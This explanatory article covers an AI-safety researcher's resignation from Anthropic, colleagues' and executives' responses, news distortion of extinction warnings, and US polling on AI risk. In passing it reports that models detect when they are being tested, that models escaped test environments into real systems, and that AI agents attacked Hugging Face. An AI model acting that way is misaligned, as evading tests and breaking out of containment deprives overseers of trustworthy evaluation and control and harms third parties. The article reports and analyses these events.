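Coxon had known the arguments since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* profile, he joined OpenAI in 2023 through a programme for newcomers to AI. A friend tried to talk him out of pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world. He stayed, assuming that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for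 safety. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he switched to safety research a week before he quit, but still had a persistent "feeling of impending doom".

### What the thread claimed

Coxon first criticized his two employers, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improvement, often called recursive self-improvement, means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

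Many people took this as an accusation of secret misconduct and called him a whistleblower. He rejects the label because he revealed no company secrets. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected the pressure to grow: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He considered the race itself irresponsible. His fifth post called it "an arrogant gamble" that "shouldn't be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat. He thought anyone trying to rush alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed. This argument concerns who is entitled to take the risk, so a person could accept it and still think extinction very unlikely.

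In the second post, Coxon forecast superhuman systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". His only support was that everyone had seen progress in each area. He told Axios about a more specific worry, that today's models can detect when people are testing them and reason about it. Developers have less reason to trust tests if they can't tell whether a system behaves well only while being tested.

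In the third post, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. This is a claim about what those people believe, and "could" covers a 1% chance as well as a 50% one. It is also too general, since Coxon wrote in his next post that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. The AI researcher Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading laboratories share Coxon's views, but isn't sure they are a majority.

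Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He named nobody, so the claim rests mainly on his word, though Marks and Yudkowsky have described something similar. Some executives have been fairly blunt in public. According to Axios, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the outlet in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Coxon told *Time* that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", since anyone could read what the chief executives had said, according to Gizmodo. His two claims can both be true if executives share their risk estimates publicly but mostly keep their fear private.

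In his sixth post, Coxon was optimistic about coordination, because warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which might require a temporary ban on improving models. The Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas translated the post, as did Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in Turkish. In the last post, Coxon asked laboratory researchers whether they would put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

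Coxon later told the *Journal* that if "doomer" meant somebody who "thinks we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing", then "I'm definitely a doomer." This warning is conditional, and together with the sixth post it suggests that he was probably not in despair. He may not always have included the condition. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security writer Hamiel (2026) paraphrases him as also saying there was a strong chance that everyone would die in the immediate future, but does not quote him. Coxon told *Wired* that he might next write independent commentary or work for an auditing body, which suggests he had not given up.

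### Colleagues who backed him

Evan Hubinger replied that evening that "Jacob is correct here". He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives the longest version of his statement.

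Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covered the next ten years, whereas Coxon had written about the end of the decade. If the risk were 10% and spread evenly, about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Some readers merged the two statements, and the *Irish Times* column gave the 10% as the risk by 2030. Hubinger had confirmed that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, but not that any of them thought it likely this decade.

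Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists Marks and Joe Benton as Anthropic safety researchers who backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". But according to the *Journal*'s profile, Benton had left for METR in late August. He later wrote that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". Benton had been on the British mathematical olympiad team with Coxon, so his support was not entirely independent. But he had worked on safety inside Anthropic, which Coxon had done for only a week.

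Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% without intervention, according to Free Press Journal. The newspaper attached a similar condition to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger's own post had none. The two estimates may be closer than they look. If Williams put the chance that nobody would intervene at one in seven, and thought intervention would remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 10%.

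Two other OpenAI safety employees wrote, in a personal capacity, that the laboratories should slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his concerns the same week and called for "extreme caution".

These statements are better evidence of what insiders think than of how dangerous AI is. Hubinger had worked at MIRI before Anthropic, so he may have worried about extinction long before he saw any of Anthropic's models. The Next Web stressed that his estimate was personal and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event.

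### The chief executive's partial agreement

Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The essay opened with two of Coxon's concerns, recursive self-improvement and the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested a temporary ban might be necessary.

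paddo concluded that Amodei shared the diagnosis and prescribed the opposite, and that agreeing with Coxon was a way for him to keep control. This overstates the difference. Coxon had welcomed the prospect of American laboratories agreeing on a pace, and within days of his thread the leaders of rival laboratories agreed publicly that it was time to slow down. They were offering something close to the first half of his remedy. The real disagreement is over who decides. Amodei would invite evaluators to watch, but Anthropic would still set its own pace, and Coxon had objected to private companies making such choices.

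### Objections to the forecast

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, said he admired Coxon's courage. He questioned Coxon's claims about the future and condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Warning people about a real danger is responsible, so whether Huang's charge is fair depends on how good the forecast is. Huang also has a commercial interest in AI development continuing, which is a reason to ask for his arguments before accepting his judgment.

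Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere, but that many AI lab employees, especially at Anthropic, are out of touch. He and his friends outside those companies find that people there work with "a religious energy", and he thinks living among them distorts anyone's sense of technical progress. He argues that many of them are also too confident about what comes next because they bet early on today's methods and were repeatedly proved right.

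These points explain how insiders could be wrong but don't show that they are. An outsider can also be out of touch, since he hasn't used the models that companies are still testing. But Lambert's point makes the support from Coxon's colleagues weaker evidence. If everyone at a company absorbs the same mood, agreement among ten employees provides much less evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately.

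His technical objection is stronger. Lambert expects recursive self-improvement to be "lossy", because AI is superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics and software engineering, but has massive limitations in intuition and creativity. People also still have to build the models and decide how to spend an organisation's resources. In a simple model, the first generation of AI takes T months to develop, and each later generation takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took. The total time for all future generations is then

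T / (1 − r).

If T is 12 months and r is 0.5, an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If r is 0.95, they would take 20 years, and if r is 1 or more, runaway progress never occurs. The real process would hit physical limits long before infinity, but in the model the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI can shorten its own development. Hubinger's fear requires r to be well below 1, and Lambert thinks human bottlenecks will keep it higher. Lambert considers the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he thinks attacks on critical infrastructure and biological risks deserve debate.

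Hamiel complains that people who predict extinction never explain how it would happen. When told that a powerful enough system would work it out, he replies, "that's magic, not technology". He cites a report by the research organisation RAND, whose researchers found no scenario in which they could show that AI definitely could threaten extinction, but couldn't rule it out either. He also recommends a rebuttal by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of inflated claims about AI.

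The usual answer to Hamiel is Yudkowsky's comparison with the chess program Stockfish, which people can expect to win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison helps only once someone has shown that an AI with a similar advantage over humanity is coming, and Lambert's doubts apply there. Hamiel is right that failing to rule something out doesn't justify an estimate of 10%. But "definitely" is a high standard for a report to meet, and the risk could be serious even if a report doesn't meet it.

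### Fear without instructions

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon for offering no evidence, as well as no advice to the public. He had not identified a project that could be shut down or a leader who should step down, and he had published no screenshots or emails. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck, observed that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company.

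Krietzberg is right, but Coxon's charge was that the companies are racing, which they do in public, so he didn't need a leaked email to prove it. Evidence would have helped most with his claim about private fear, but he could have provided it only by exposing colleagues who had confided in him. Forlini thought the lack of detail might make speaking out easier for researchers who don't want the burden of proof.

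The complaint about advice is stronger. Coxon appealed directly to laboratory researchers, yet he took his message to a mass audience on a media tour the day he posted it. A friend of Forlini's who covers the arts asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini found no answer in the thread. Citizens can ask politicians for a temporary ban, but Coxon mentioned one in passing and didn't ask the public to act on it.

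Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) raised a different doubt, suggesting that he might have done more good by staying because companies need concerned researchers to raise these issues internally. The question is fair, since Coxon had just moved into safety research, but a recent arrival in a company of several thousand people had little say over whether it joined a race. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he didn't expect his departure to slow the race by itself and saw it as one more insider speaking out.

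### Suspicions of marketing and of a campaign

When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people took his post for either a terrible gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. Hamiel has long argued that AI companies are boasting when they talk about extinction, because a product that could wipe out humanity must be powerful. He saw the lack of any attempt to silence Coxon as a sign of this. Anthropic, which has since listed on Nasdaq, told CBS only that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

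The theory that such warnings serve as advertisements for AI fits Coxon poorly. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which is also preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning that worked as an advertisement would raise their value, but the ban he suggested would presumably lower it. The theory also does not explain why Hubinger would tell investors that his company had no plan for controlling its future products.

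Others suspected a plot to bring in regulation that would favour the biggest companies. They could point to real coordination. Coxon gave the *Journal* an exclusive interview, which it published 18 minutes before his thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and now forecasts AI development, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Non-profit researchers quickly amplified his statements, and some of their funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

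Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks it fell well short of a mass political campaign. He suspects that Coxon told some advocacy groups beforehand and asked them to spread the news, which is normal practice. He thinks everyone involved was surprised by what happened next. That seems right, since organisations able to produce 169 million views on demand would presumably have done so before.

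### Why this warning spread

Several more senior people had issued similar warnings. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, is a closer comparison. He led the Safeguards Research Team, which worked to stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons or flattering them into distorted beliefs. His job gave him much better standing than Coxon had to speak about safety, but his letter drew about a million views.

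Sharma quit to study poetry, warning in a letter that "the world is in peril." The letter closed with a William Stafford poem about holding a thread that other people can't see, and the internet mocked it. The Frontair View's *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* calls the letter cryptic and connects it to Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic revealed two months later. The timing doesn't show that Sharma had Mythos in mind.

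Coxon's warning was much plainer than Sharma's. It also followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and a senior colleague immediately endorsed it. Because these three differences occurred together, comparing the two men can't show which mattered most.

Coxon explained the thread's spread as "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the summer's escapes. Lambert similarly compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the year's events had since dried out. paddo credits the replies from Hubinger and the others, because a warning confirmed by the head of alignment science is harder to dismiss than one man's claim. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also found the replies more shocking than the thread. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's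 resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but Hubinger had replied within hours, so nobody can say how far the thread would have gone without him.

Zvi Mowshowitz called what happened a preference cascade, in which people admit an opinion they have been hiding once others do, and each admission makes the next easier. Some of this probably happened, though insiders' fears of extinction were hardly secret after Hinton and several company heads signed a statement on the risk in 2023.

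Lichtenberg points to anger about data centres, which most Americans opposed by the spring of 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that year's first quarter. This anger helps explain why Coxon did better than Leike, but it explains less about Sharma, who quit in the month that opinion began to turn.

Lichtenberg's other explanation relies partly on chance. In an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy those before them. Suppose each reader has a private hunch about a warning, each hunch has a two-in-three chance of being right, and readers decide in turn whether to share the warning after seeing what earlier readers did. If the first two share it, a third reader with a negative hunch is outnumbered two to one and shares it too. So does everyone afterwards, and their choices add no information. In this model,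 everyone in the cascade makes the wrong choice one time in five. An early accident, such as which accounts post first, can therefore determine whether a warning reaches a million people or a hundred million.

A warning's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is true, though a true warning can spread just as widely through a cascade. Hubinger and Marks had formed their opinions about AI before the thread appeared, so they were not copying the crowd.

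### What followed

Several events that people associate with Coxon began before he posted anything, although the *Journal*'s profile says a global reckoning "all started with a guy nobody had ever heard of".

| Event in 2026 | Date | Relation to the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI companies ask the US government to help pace AI development | July | Earlier |
| Benton leaves Anthropic for METR | Late August | Earlier |
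| Hubinger and others back Coxon | From 8 September | Direct response |
| Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board | 9 September | Almost certainly arranged earlier |
| Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell" | By 10 September | Direct response |
| Amodei publishes his essay on pacing | 12 September | Possibly hastened |
| Senator Bernie Sanders works on a bill to pause AI | September | Drafting had already begun |

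The July statement matters most for judging Coxon's influence on the companies. More than 1,100 employees signed it, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* later reported over 1,200 signatures. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI research, but they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. The statement was called "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei's title was "We Must Pace the Frontier". Both companies had paused some evaluations over the summer, after their models' escapes. The industry was already discussing a slower pace, and Coxon's thread probably made its leaders talk about it sooner and more openly.

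His effect on politicians is easier to see. Within about two days, politicians of both American parties were discussing human extinction, which Lichtenberg says none of the earlier departures had achieved. Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. Neither proposal had yet become law, and Lambert suspects that some politicians took up an issue that was already gaining attention.

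President Trump said that the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". In the sixth post, Coxon had been hopeful about American laboratories but doubtful about stopping a race between countries, and the responses in the first week showed the same split between companies and governments.

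## News coverage and the public's reaction

Most people probably learned of these warnings from a headline or a short news item. In three of the best-known cases, the short version changed how sure the researcher sounded, dropped a condition, or attributed one person's claim to another. Pollsters also asked the public about AI and extinction, and headline writers shortened some of the answers in much the same way.

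### Three statements and their headlines

On 1 May 2023, *The New York Times* wrote that a part of Geoffrey Hinton regretted his life's work. By early that afternoon, Prakash (2023) had retold the interview for *Fortune* in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, with a headline stating that Hinton "says he regrets his life's work". The headline left out "a part of him" and made the reporter's paraphrase appear to be Hinton's own statement. It also gave a reason for his regret, that it can be hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI. Hinton had said something similar to the *Times*, but he later gave a different reason.

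In its coverage of the August 2025 remarks about retirement, Futurism attributed Nate Soares's expectation of extinction to Dan Hendrycks as well, although Hendrycks had only said "if we're around". A 2026 headline described Soares as "So Sure We're All Going to Die" without mentioning that he had put the probability at more than 50% within ten years.

*Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026), published the day after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, combines two people's claims in its headline. Coxon had written about the end of the decade and gave no probability. The year 2036 comes from Evan Hubinger, who estimated the risk at more than 10% within ten years. The headline attributes Hubinger's date to Coxon and omits the probability, though the article itself credits the estimate to Hubinger. A picture caption claimed that Anthropic knows the risk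 "but chooses to suppress it". Neither man had claimed that, and Hubinger had just described the risk in public while working at Anthropic.

This mistake didn't make Coxon's warning more alarming, since 2036 is about six years later than the date he gave. *The Irish Times* did exaggerate when it moved Hubinger's 10% figure forward to 2030. A Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, "Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough", kept the two men's statements separate by giving each his own sentence, so an accurate version need not be much longer.

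### What Americans told pollsters

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's thread. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none, and 15% couldn't answer.

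The scale had no numbers, so one person might call Hubinger's 10% moderate and another might call it significant. It also had no step between "moderate" and "very small", so someone who thought the risk was about 3% had to round up or down. Without the people who chose "moderate", the total falls from 63% to 37%.

Other national polls followed within about a month. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov poll, and The Straits Times reported one by Reuters and Ipsos. Quinnipiac University Poll published its own in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a Turkish report, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, adds its sample size. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* summarised a poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*.

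| Poll (2026) | Adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 | How big the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry they haven't |
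| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, published in October | Not given | Whether AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |

The results range from 33% to 73%, but much of the gap depends on how strong an answer the pollster counted. Similar shares of Americans gave strong answers in all three polls: 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, 37% chose one of Politico's top two answers, and 33% saw a high risk in the ABC poll. The totals of 63% and 73% also include people who gave milder answers, such as the 35% who told Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned.

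Even the strong answers are hard to interpret. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" human survival, and two people who both put the danger at 1% could reasonably answer differently, one very concerned because extinction would be so bad and the other not concerned because it is so unlikely. In April 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction and found that people ranked them differently by concern than by likelihood. That month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 Americans to check and extend some of YouGov's work, and asked separately about worry and about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years.

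The 2023 survey also suggests that some people will call nearly any disaster somewhat likely when a pollster asks about it, which is a reason not to take every answer literally. In the survey, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons, but 25% also thought so of an alien invasion.

### From "concerned" to "terrified"

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is about the Politico poll, which measured how big people thought the risk was, not how they felt about it. In a YouGov (2026) survey five months earlier, people picked from a list all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. The most common were "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%), while 23% chose "scared". Some people may well have become frightened over the summer, but the Politico poll can't show whether they did.

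Other headlines exaggerated less. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed Quinnipiac's "concerned" to "fear", although nearly half of those people were only somewhat concerned. CBS's article reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The title of Salvanto's video report for the network, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, turned that worry into a prediction, though people can worry about something without expecting it to happen.

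Americans who read headlines that most of the country is terrified could overestimate their neighbours' fear, just as AE Studio's survey found that alignment researchers overestimated their colleagues' pessimism. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gave the 63% figure with its proper wording and, like Blaze Media, warned against treating majority opinion as a good guide to whether the danger is real.

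### The same question since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The wording stays the same, so the answers are easier to compare over time than those from the September 2026 polls. The first two results come from YouGov's April and November 2023 surveys. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the total for late 2024, and the 2026 figures come from the April survey that included the list of feelings.

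| Date | Adults | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | Not given | Not given | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

YouGov conducted the first survey five days after Yudkowsky's article appeared in *TIME*. Over the next three years, Hinton left Google, the heads of several AI companies signed a statement about extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In April 2026, the total expressing concern was one point lower than in the first survey, well within the margin of error of 3.8 points. The warnings may have had no lasting effect on this answer, or concern might have stayed at its 2024 level without them.

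People more familiar with AI tended to be more worried about it. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024 the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% overall. This may be partly because people who already worry about AI read more about it.

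According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published on 15 September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Democrats had begun to overtake Republicans in worry about AI before Coxon wrote anything. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a survey from late June on the growing use of AI in daily life.

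| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Public concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared in that period and the best-known warnings followed within months, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures. Since then, the national level of concern has barely changed, while concern has fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats.

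This may be partly because people take their cue from politicians they trust. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", while Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. But the size of the gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

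### Why these polls can't measure one warning

YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race fell slightly, from 46% in April 2023 to 43% in November. In May, after Hinton left Google, Slashdot reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll under the title *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. The 15-point gap between that poll and YouGov's April poll may reflect their different questions rather than alarm caused by Hinton and the other warnings that spring.

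The gap between two polls has several parts:

difference = change in opinion + effect of wording + difference between samples + chance.

A change in public opinion between two polls reflects the effect of a warning and of everything else that happened between them. If the polls ask different questions, nobody can tell how much of the gap in their results comes from the wording. Even asking the same question twice couldn't have isolated the effect of Coxon's thread. Within five days, Hubinger had endorsed the thread, Amodei had called for a slower pace, and politicians of both parties had discussed extinction. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face two months before the thread.

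The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a different question that Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March. In August 36% said AI was having a negative impact on society, and by 20 September it was 39%, the highest so far. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error for a share of 39% among 1,277 people is about 2.7 points. If the August poll was the same size, the margin on the difference between the two polls is about 3.8 points, so a three-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac also found little change in another general attitude between March and late September, when 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

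Neither question was about extinction, so fear of extinction may have grown even though these answers did not change. Reuters and Ipsos also found that 69% of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but people can follow a story without believing it. An experiment that randomly assigned some people to hear a warning would avoid most of these problems.

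### Expecting extinction and ranking it low

A poll from before the summer's events suggests that believing in the danger doesn't make people treat it as urgent. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue.

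That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 8% of those who thought extinction likely. Because the published shares are rounded, the second figure could be as low as about 4% or as high as 11%. Among all voters, 6% called AI a top issue. People who expected AI to end humanity therefore seem to have been hardly more likely to call it one.

Some voters may care about extinction and still put the rent first, so it is too harsh to say they don't care. Others may think extinction is a long way off or that no candidate could prevent it, and some may not have meant their answer very seriously. Similarly, in 1946 nearly all Americans accepted that the atomic bomb was dangerous, but half said they weren't worried about it at all.

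*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. It quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, who mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI would end up. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He sounds a little like the apple picker who said "Let it come" that year. His view is close to resignation, though it wasn't prompted by a researcher's despair.

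Most Americans are not fatalistic when a pollster offers them a remedy. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Respondents give up nothing by expressing such support, and their answers depend on the choices offered. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. A middle option probably attracts people who would otherwise choose a pause.

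In the Politico poll, the share of respondents who saw at least a moderate risk was 15 points higher than the share who wanted a pause. So at least 15% saw such a risk and did not ask for a pause, and the figure is higher if anyone who saw little or no risk wanted one.

### Fear for the species and fear for the job

Theusch's first concern was his own job. He imagined self-driving trucks running up and down I-35 day and night, and he mentioned *Terminator* when talking about what other people can relate to. Someone counting worried Americans could easily include him among those who fear human extinction.

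When pollsters ask about job loss and extinction separately, many more people worry about job loss. In the ABC poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's April survey, 76% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would replace human jobs, and 45% that it would end the human race. Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. CBS found that people who were pessimistic about AI also tended to fear for jobs.

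People who fear serious harm from AI often worry more about misuse than about runaway AI. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Yudkowsky, Soares and Coxon have mostly warned about the second. General measures of worry, such as Pew's comparison of concern with excitement, are therefore weak evidence of whether those warnings have persuaded anyone.

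Opposition to data centres may be a third strand of the public's reaction. Talking Points Memo considers it distinct from the fear of extinction, though both involve hostility to the same industry.

### Young adults

Young people have grown warier of AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found that their excitement had dropped as their worry rose, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) linked their wariness to concern that AI will take jobs. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The AP-NORC poll also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

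The questions behind these results were about daily life, society and the speed of development, so the answers don't show that young people expect to die young, as Yudkowsky told them to in 2023. Where a pollster did ask young people about a particular harm, the clearest result was about work. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic. People starting their careers have good reason to fear job losses, whatever they think about superintelligence.

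YouGov's April survey, which asked about feelings directly, doesn't show young adults as the most frightened group.

| Feeling about advances in AI | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 39% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| Scared | 20% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| Overwhelmed | 18% | 18% | 8% | 14% |
| Excited | 22% | 25% | 13% | 5% |

With only 200 to 300 people in each group, the differences in "scared" are too small to be meaningful. The gap in "concerned" between the youngest and the oldest is large enough to be real, and it is evidence against the idea that the young are especially afraid. Young people were more likely than people aged 45 to 64 to feel overwhelmed, but a student can feel overwhelmed by new software without thinking about extinction. The April survey came before the summer's incidents and Coxon's thread, so it can't show how young people felt in the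 autumn.

These polls don't show how many people, young or old, are suffering. Someone who answers "very concerned" may think about the matter only briefly when a pollster asks, or may lie awake over it. The therapists who described patients in a constant state of emergency were talking about people who work on existential risk, so their accounts are a poor guide to how common such distress is among everyone else.

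## Experiments on frightening and fatalistic messages

Since the early 1950s, psychologists have tested whether frightening messages lead people to look after their teeth, give up smoking or get vaccinated. Because researchers choose at random who gets a message, these experiments can isolate its effect, which the polls taken after Jacob Coxon's thread could not.

### Why fear can lead to action or avoidance

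People often react defensively to frightening messages. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three such reactions that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953. People stop thinking about the subject, become hostile towards whoever raised it, or avoid the message by forgetting it or deciding that the threat is minor.

The psychologist Kim Witte later proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when people act on a threat and when they avoid thinking about it. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* explains, people assess the threat and then what they can do about it. A smoker who hears about lung cancer considers how bad it would be and how likely she is to get it. If that alarms her, she asks whether quitting would really lower her risk (response efficacy) and whether she could manage to quit (self-efficacy). If she answers yes to both, she tries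 to control the danger by quitting. If she answers no to either, she tries to control her fear instead, perhaps by deciding that doctors exaggerate. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls these two responses danger control and fear control.

The theory fits the Americans who in 1946 accepted that the bomb was dangerous but saw no use in worrying about it. It fits extinction from AI less well. A smoker can protect herself, but nobody can escape a superintelligence alone, so a listener also has to believe that enough other people will join in and that governments will respond. Some people also dismiss a warning because they have examined the forecast and found it weak, not because they are controlling their fear.

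### What fear appeals achieve on average

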